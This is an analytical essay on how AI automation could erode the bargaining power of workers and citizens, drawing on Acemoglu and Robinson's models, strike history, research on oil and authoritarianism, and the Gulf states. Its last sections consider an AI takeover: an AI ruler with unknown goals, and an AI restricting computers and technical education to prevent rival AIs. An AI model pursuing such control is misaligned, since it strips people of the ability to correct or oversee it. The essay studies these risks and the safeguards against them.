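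Work is not forced just because software supervises it. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, could hire a courier, tell her which streets to take and refuse to hire her again if she was late, but she could still turn down the job. A 1930 convention of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, defines forced labour as work that people have not volunteered for and do "under the menace of any penalty". Under that definition, what happens to the courier if she refuses matters more than how closely the AI directs her.

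Laws against forced labour have not ended it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an ILO estimate of more than 12.3 million forced labourers worldwide, about two-thirds of them working for private employers outside the sex trade. Many took the job on a promise of good conditions and discovered only on arrival that they could not leave. An AI could make such promises to far more people than a human recruiter can, but it would still need someone or something to stop them leaving.

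Employers can also avoid labour laws. Oil shipping companies registered their vessels in countries with weak labour rules, and the United States pressed Lebanon to exempt oil companies from its labour law. The owner of a data centre can likewise choose which country to build it in, although moving it later would be difficult. Legal protection for maintainers would therefore depend on governments that the AI or its owners could neither control nor easily avoid, and in the managed-role scenario those governments have already lost power.

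### When workers become interchangeable

Even when almost anyone could do a job by following an AI's instructions, the AI can replace a worker quickly only if a replacement is close enough to arrive in time and the AI can check the work before a mistake does serious damage.

Even scarce skills may not protect workers if their employer can bring in replacements. When Palestinian Arabs struck at the port, the railway and the refinery in Haifa in 1936, the British used naval engineers to run the trains and Jewish workers to run the port and refinery.

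Specialists would find it hard to protect themselves for long by refusing to teach the AI what they know. If ten people know how to tune a machine, the AI needs a good explanation from only one of them, and each has a reason to sell it before somebody else does. A coerced specialist might give misleading answers, but the AI could check them against answers from the other nine. Refusal would work best where nobody can put the skill into words, or where learning it takes years of practice on the real machine.

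### When a strike would still work

To win, strikers need to hold out longer than their employer can manage without them. Suppose an AI has 60 days of spare parts and strikers have 30 days of food. If replacements need 20 days of training, the AI can have them at work before either side runs out. If training takes two years, the AI can't replace the strikers in time, but they still run out of food before it runs out of parts. They would win only if they had more than 60 days of food or if other people fed them.

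The strikers at K3 closed an important pumping station but still lost, because they depended on the oil company for basic supplies. An AI that supplied its workers' food, water and electricity would have the same advantage. Workers with their own farms, or with neighbours outside the AI's control, would be much harder to starve.

The maintainers would also have to agree to stop work. Miners could talk where no manager was present, but workers wearing the AI's microphones would be overheard. In 1873 Friedrich Engels dismissed the general strike, arguing that workers organised well enough to carry one out could already overthrow the state. After watching the Russian strikes of 1905, Rosa Luxemburg argued that many separate disputes could join into one movement without a single organisation behind them. Maintainers would have more hope with the kind of strike she described, because an AI could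 probably find and remove a union's leaders more easily than it could prevent a thousand local disputes.

Workers might need hardly any organisation to slow the AI down. A technician can follow every instruction exactly but report only what she is asked about, and let a bearing wear out when she would once have replaced it. If many people did this, the AI would lose some of the careful work it depended on, and there would be no strike for it to break. Force could make workers return to their posts, as it did in Iraq, but it would be less useful for making them notice signs of a fault, such as a faint smell of burning.

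A successful strike would give the AI a strong reason to replace the strikers. European governments granted miners reforms, and planners later helped convert Europe's economies to oil. More than half a century passed between the strikes of 1889 and the post-war pipelines, which gave workers time to win rights that outlasted their power to cut off the coal supply. Maintainers might have only a few years before robots could replace them. A pay rise would be worth less to them than gains the AI could not take back once it had enough robots, such as independent courts with the power to enforce their rulings, or control over the electricity supply.

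## How those in power would treat a population they do not need

The maintainers could at least threaten to stop work. The rest of the population in the managed-role scenario would have no work to withhold, and a ruler with robot soldiers would not need them to fight either. Such a ruler would have five options:

- Support them as citizens, with a secure income and a vote that can change the government.
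- Keep them quiet with benefits but give them no say.
- Repress them through surveillance, arrests or force.
- Neglect them and leave them to live on whatever they still own.
- Kill them.

Only benefits without a say, repression, or a mixture of the two would produce the controlled population that the scenario describes.

### An elite facing revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2005) argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* that an elite hands power to a majority that wants to tax it only when people can threaten strikes, riots or a revolution, and the elite can't end the threat by giving up less.

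In their model, a rich elite starts with all the political power. When a revolt threatens, it can promise to share its income, create a democracy, or repress. If it does not repress, the citizens decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds and the elite loses everything, but part of the economy is lost too. The outcome depends mainly on four quantities:

- θ, the elite's share of national income
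- μ, the share of income that a revolution would destroy
- p, the chance that the elite keeps a promise to share its income
- κ, the share of income that repression would cost

The citizens gain from a revolution only if the elite's share of income, θ, is greater than the share the revolution would destroy, μ. Suppose a country has 100 people and an income of $100. Ten rich people receive $60, and the other 90 receive $40. A revolution that destroyed half the economy would leave the 90 with $50, which is more than they had before. If it destroyed 70 per cent, they would have only $30 and would be worse off.

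Suppose also that a democracy would tax every income at 40 per cent and divide the money equally. If nothing were wasted, the majority would then have $60 and the elite $40. The elite would rather promise the same transfer and keep its power, but it could cancel the payments once the threat of revolution had passed. If the majority sees only a 30 per cent chance that the elite will keep its word, the promise raises the majority's expected income to $46, which is less than the $50 it could get from a revolution that destroyed half the economy. The elite must then either accept democracy, which would cost it $20, a third of its income, or repress the majority, which it will do if repression costs less.

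If the citizens saw an 80 per cent chance that the elite would keep its word, a promise of $12.50 would be enough to prevent a revolution. The elite would expect to lose only $10, so it would repress the citizens only if repression cost less than $10.

| Would a revolution pay? | Would promises prevent it? | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|
| No | No promise needed | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Shares some income, or represses if that is cheaper |
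| Yes | No | Creates a democracy, or represses if that is cheaper |

The elite also represses when even democracy would not satisfy the citizens. The model does not include killing people who pose no threat, because its elite would gain nothing from it.

### Cheaper repression

AI could make repression easier by replacing the people who carry it out. Governments cannot always rely on their armies to repress a population. In June 1989 the Chinese Communist Party used tanks to crush the pro-democracy movement in Tiananmen Square. When the Romanian government turned to its army that December, the army sided with the demonstrators and only the secret police stayed loyal. Acemoglu and Robinson begin by assuming that repression always works, but they say a better theory would treat the military as having interests of its own. If robot soldiers always obeyed, the simpler assumption would fit them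 better than it fits human armies.

Repression also does less economic damage when the economy doesn't need its victims. In South Africa, according to Acemoglu and Robinson, the white economy came to depend more on the African majority as it developed. The apartheid government banned, imprisoned, tortured and murdered its opponents, but the resulting disruption, together with foreign sanctions, gradually made the system less profitable. If machines had done the work, sanctions could still have hurt, but repression would have disrupted production much less. In the managed-role scenario, a ruler would have to be more careful with the maintainers and their families than with anyone else.

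The best evidence that AI can help a government prevent protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) compared local governments' purchases of face-recognition technology with records of unrest. Officials bought more after protests, and where they had bought more, weather that usually brings people out to protest had less effect. The study covers one country with a large human police force, so it shows that AI can make repression more effective, not that a government could do without police. It also measures only protest, so people who stayed at home may have been just as angry.

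AI could make a revolution less attractive too. If AI ran the farms, water supply and power stations, overthrowing its owner might destroy nearly everything people lived on. In the model, μ would then be close to 1 and a revolution would not be worthwhile. The elite would have no reason to make concessions, which would hurt the people who depended on them, but it would also have no reason to repress anyone. The controlled population in the scenario therefore requires a ruler who is strong enough to impose control but still has something to fear.

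The ruler might fear sabotage or a rival AI. A commenter on the forum post *The benevolence of the butcher* points out that if a few owners of AI left everyone else alone, the others could build their own AGI later. To prevent this, the owners would have to take or control the world's natural resources. A ruler could therefore safely neglect people only if they lacked the chips, energy or knowledge to catch up.

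Extreme inequality would make both sides more willing to fight. If the elite in the example received $95 of the $100 instead of $60, everyone else would gain from a revolution unless it destroyed at least 95 per cent of the economy. The same 40 per cent tax would cost the elite $34 instead of $20, so the elite would also spend more to avoid democracy. In an earlier paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson suppose that the elite can hire an army that always prevents revolution. The elite hires it when it costs less than the taxes democracy would bring. The elite can then avoid democracy by sharing some income in a fairly equal society, or by using force in a very unequal one, so democracy is most likely to emerge at levels of inequality in between. If almost all income went to the owners of AI, society would be at the very unequal end.

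### Rights that outlast the threat

People rarely threaten a government for long. They run out of money, get tired or go back to work, and the elite then has less reason to keep its promises. Parliament took the 1848 petition of the Chartists, a British movement for wider voting rights, more seriously than their others, and they presented it during revolutions across Europe. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that politicians listened only while the danger lasted. Democracy helps solve this problem because it is harder to take back than a payment, so people who are briefly powerful can use that power to gain a lasting say in decisions.

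Acemoglu and Robinson cite the sociologist Göran Therborn's observation that many countries became democratic after wars. Citizens make up the army, so they have considerable power until the government sends them home, as in Germany after the First World War. This pattern supports the idea that governments give rights to people they need, but it does not prove it, because losing a war also discredits rulers.

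When the established democracies shrank their armies, they didn't take the vote away from ordinary people. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied army sizes in 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made it possible to supply much larger armies in the nineteenth century. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful.

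This is encouraging because it shows rights can outlast one of the reasons for granting them. But governments still needed the former soldiers as workers and taxpayers. Nobody has seen what happens to voting rights when a government no longer needs its citizens for anything.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a democracy lasts if the elite would lose more by overthrowing it than by living under it. They think British democracy survived partly because the elite had much to lose from a coup and partly because voters never threatened them with radical redistribution. With AI, a coup could require fewer people, so the elite could have less to lose by attempting one. If income from machines replaced wages, voters would also need much more redistribution than British voters did, which would give the elite more reason to attempt a coup.

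Voters could try to reduce the danger by accepting a constitutional limit on taxes. *A Theory of Political Transitions* includes such a limit, which can leave the poor better off by keeping the rich from overthrowing the government. In an AI economy, even a low tax rate might raise enough money to support everyone. But the bargain would protect people only if the elite still believed that a coup could fail or would do them some harm.

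In their book, Acemoglu and Robinson were optimistic about the future of democracy, partly because education and technology had made ordinary people's skills more important relative to land and machines. This had narrowed the gap between the elite and everyone else, which left them less to fight over. AGI that replaced those skills would remove this reason for optimism.

### Land instead of votes

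Some rulers have given people valuable assets to avoid giving them power. Acemoglu and Robinson describe a 1949 reform in South Korea that redistributed half of the country's farmland, and reforms in Taiwan between 1949 and 1953 that redistributed about a quarter. Both governments feared that rural discontent would help the communists. For decades afterward, both countries remained less democratic than others with similar incomes. In the Philippines, where communism was less of a threat, the elite did not carry out a comparable reform.

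A ruler can reward only some people for their support. In the 1930s the Mexican government gave land to small groups of peasants who supported the ruling party. An AI elite could likewise favour people with the skills to organise a revolt.

These examples also show that competition between rulers can help ordinary people. South Korean peasants benefited because a rival government in the North offered them land. But they mattered to both governments because they could farm, fight or support an uprising. Two AI states with automated armies might compete just as fiercely for chips and territory without caring which side the population supported.

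Taking back land is also harder than stopping a monthly payment, particularly if the people who farm the land can feed themselves. A ruler that wanted to keep people dependent would therefore prefer to give them benefits it could withdraw.

In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people may take small concessions as a sign of weakness and demand more, which leaves the elite to choose between repression and full democracy. A ruler avoids this problem if it is obviously strong enough to win a fight. Better weapons could therefore make a ruler more generous as well as more brutal, because it could make concessions without appearing weak.

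### What oil did to dictatorships

Drago and Laine compare AI income with oil income, since both can fund a government without much help from its citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but exports of other commodities did not.

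Ross considered three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support. They can also spend more on security forces. Finally, growth based on oil may not bring the social changes, such as better education and new kinds of work, that usually encourage democracy. All three could apply to income from AI.

But countries with oil also differ from others in history, religion and neighbours, any of which might explain the pattern. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing each country with its own past, using data from as far back as 1800. They found no evidence that resource wealth prevented democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they concluded that 45 had benefited politically or were unaffected and eight might have been harmed.

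Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence that oil hindered democracy before the 1970s. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person a year until 1918, and for decades afterwards a few Western companies kept most of the profits. In the 1970s, governments took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept less favourable contracts.

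From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted a country as an oil producer only if it produced at least $500 worth of oil per person, the other countries became democratic five times as often as the oil producers.

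Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo interpreted the 53 countries. Most of those countries became more democratic over time, but the rest of the world did so faster. Looking only at the 53 is like judging a medicine by how many patients recovered after taking it, without checking how many recovered without it.

Oil had little measurable effect on democracy while foreign companies kept most of the money from it, and a much larger effect after governments took control of that money. If AI is similar, a dictator who owned the data centres would be in a stronger position than one whose country only used a lot of AI. But a government that earned nothing from AI could be in trouble if its citizens lost their jobs and stopped paying taxes, a problem that poor oil states before the 1970s did not have.

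The effect varies by region. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. A possible reason, suggested by Acemoglu and Robinson's model, is that the rich have less to fear from voters when oil pays for schools and pensions. AI income might have the same effect if the public owned it, but not if it belonged to the elite that voters wanted to tax.

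Ross's later literature review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable, which is a narrower claim than that oil destroys democracy. Andersen and Ross likewise tested how often dictatorships become democratic, not how often democracies collapse. The oil evidence is therefore a good reason to expect AI income to help existing dictators stay in power, but much weaker evidence that established democracies would stop serving their citizens.

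### Norway and the Gulf

Norway was already a rich democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it remained one. Its government saved much of the oil money in a public fund and spends part of it on public services. But Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government never became independent of them. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a large new income well, but it doesn't show that a democracy could do so after its citizens' work had lost its value.

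The Gulf monarchies come close to the option of keeping people quiet with benefits. Their rulers have used oil money to provide citizens with public-sector jobs, cheap services and low taxes, but have given them little say in government. Most citizens are comfortable, and many would not describe themselves as a controlled population.

The Gulf also has a counterpart to the maintainers in its foreign workers. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners far outnumber citizens and do most of the work in private companies. They include engineers and doctors as well as builders and cleaners. They can't vote, and those who lose their jobs may have to leave the country. Both economies would stop without them, but employers can replace almost any one of them from abroad.

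In the Gulf states, skilled workers without political rights live alongside a supported population with little power, as the managed-role scenario requires. But the supported citizens are a privileged minority with relatives in the government and the army, whereas in the scenario they are a majority that nobody needs. Gulf rulers also depend on loyal citizens to staff their security forces and defend their claim to rule. An AI with robot guards would not have that reason to be generous.

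### What it would cost to support everyone

The world has about 8 billion people and produces very roughly $120 trillion in goods and services a year, or $15,000 per person. The table shows what it would cost to give everyone a fixed amount, assuming the population and the price of basic goods stay the same.

| Support per person per year | Total cost | Share of output today | Share after output rises tenfold |
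|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $16 trillion | 13% | 1.3% |
| $5,000 | $40 trillion | 33% | 3.3% |
| $15,000 | $120 trillion | 100% | 10% |

An income of $5,000 a year would pay for a modest life in many countries. Providing it to everyone today would take a third of the world's output, though much of that would replace what people already earn. If output rose tenfold, it would take about 3 per cent. The cost could be higher if AI made land or energy more expensive, as Barnett fears, but the owners of the machines could still pay it and live in great luxury.

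Those in power might not want to support a population they do not need, even if they could. Rich countries could already do far more for the world's poorest people than they do. Year after year, most have missed the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of their national income in aid. They have no reason to fear that the people they fail to help will overthrow them.

Economic growth would let a ruler with only a little goodwill give people much more, but it would not help them if the ruler were unwilling to share anything. A ruler willing to spend 4 per cent of world output on other people could give each of them $600 a year today, or $6,000 if output rose tenfold.

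Economic growth would not make a purely selfish ruler choose benefits over repression. Suppose it costs $5,000 a year to keep a person content and $500 to keep them under guard with the bare minimum of food. The ruler would save $4,500 a year per person by choosing the guards, however rich the economy became. Such a ruler would choose benefits only if they cost less than repression, or worked so much better that they were worth the extra money.

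A very rich ruler would have little to gain from killing people to save money, since giving them all a modest living would cost little of its income. It would be more likely to kill them out of fear or hatred, or to take the land they lived on. But people can also die without anyone deciding to kill them. Refugees in many camps cannot legally work or move freely, and their food rations shrink when donors give less. If a ruler cut support a little each year, people could eventually starve.

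### Whether pensioners prove the opposite

The post *The benevolence of the butcher* imagines about 10,000 people who own all the AI and robots. They could trade with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Whether they kept a promise to pay everyone an income from AI profits would then depend on their goodwill, because everyone else could neither strike nor win a fight against robots. The title refers to Adam Smith's remark that people get their dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence.

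A commenter replies that governments collect taxes through the threat of force rather than goodwill, and that voters control the government through formal rules that could remain even if wages disappeared. The commenter doubts that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive so much of the national income. Rich people also depend on rules, since the state has to enforce their property rights.

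Rules protect pensioners, for example, even though most have stopped working and few could fight. Democracies pay them an income and treat their illnesses at great expense, and governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. If need were the only thing that protected people, pensioners should be among the first to suffer.

But pensioners have powerful allies among the people whom the economy still needs. Today's workers expect to grow old, so they want the pension system to survive, and many would have to support their own parents if it didn't. Soldiers, police officers and nurses would be unlikely to help a government that left their parents to starve.

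Pensioners are also protected because they vote, often in large numbers, and because most people believe they have earned their pensions. Voters can also believe that people who have never worked deserve support. Democracies support people with severe lifelong disabilities, including some who have no close family, and few voters would call that a waste of money. This is evidence that governments sometimes help people for moral reasons, although the taxpayers and care workers who act on those beliefs do have leverage over governments.

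If nearly everyone became a pensioner, the vote and the moral beliefs would remain, but there would be few workers left to back them. The maintainers might be the last people with leverage, and a ruler could make them less likely to use it on everyone else's behalf by giving them separate housing, schools and hospitals.

The post's author accepts that institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, but expects those in charge to gradually discover how much they can do without being stopped. The commenter thinks a democracy could be much more stable than past monarchies, even if labour were worthless, because it has fewer legitimate challengers and a settled way to replace its leaders. The commenter also argues that reliable AI could strengthen formal rules, and Laine raises the same possibility.

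Whether a vote would still protect people would depend largely on whom military AI obeyed. If it followed lawful orders and refused unlawful ones, a vote might protect people better than it does now. If it obeyed one person just as reliably, the vote would be useless.

The post suggests giving everyone part of a cryptographic key, so that the AI would accept an order only if enough people approved. It would take millions of people acting together to block the government, but they would have leverage that did not depend on their work. The author does not know how to make this work in practice and doubts that it could extend beyond one country. People elsewhere would still depend on the goodwill of foreign voters.

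### If the ruler is an AI

Human rulers grow up among the people they govern. They have relatives, religions and reputations, and some enjoy being popular. They also age, so they have to worry about what their successors will do to their families. An AI ruler might have none of these reasons to treat people well, although its developers might have made it care about people more than any dictator does.

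Acemoglu and Robinson's model still applies to whether an AI ruler would make concessions, but it can't predict what the ruler would want. The elite in their model wants income. An AI might want computing power, or something no human has ever wanted, and it might consider a population harmless, useful for research or an obstacle. This uncertainty is one reason Greenblatt's and Levin's estimates of how many people would survive a takeover differ so much.

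An AI might be better than a human elite at making promises that people believe. If people could inspect its goals and confirm that it intended to keep paying them, p in the model would be close to 1. But the elite's reason to create a democracy is that people don't trust its promises, so an AI that people trusted could prevent revolt with benefits and keep all the power. People would be safe only as long as its goals stayed the same, and they couldn't correct it if those goals had been slightly wrong from the beginning.

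If nobody could verify the AI's goals, people would have more reason to resist it, but robot guards and dependence on the AI for food would leave them little chance of success. The main threat to the AI would be people who could build or free another AI. An AI that wanted to spare people but feared a rival would therefore have a motive to restrict computers, laboratories and technical education, even if it left people free in most other ways.

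AIs might also protect people to avoid fighting each other. A commenter on *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that kings often survive because removing them would start a struggle over who rules next. If many AIs shared power under nominal human authority, each might prefer that arrangement to a war with the others. People would then be safe, like a constitutional monarch, as long as the AIs found the arrangement useful.
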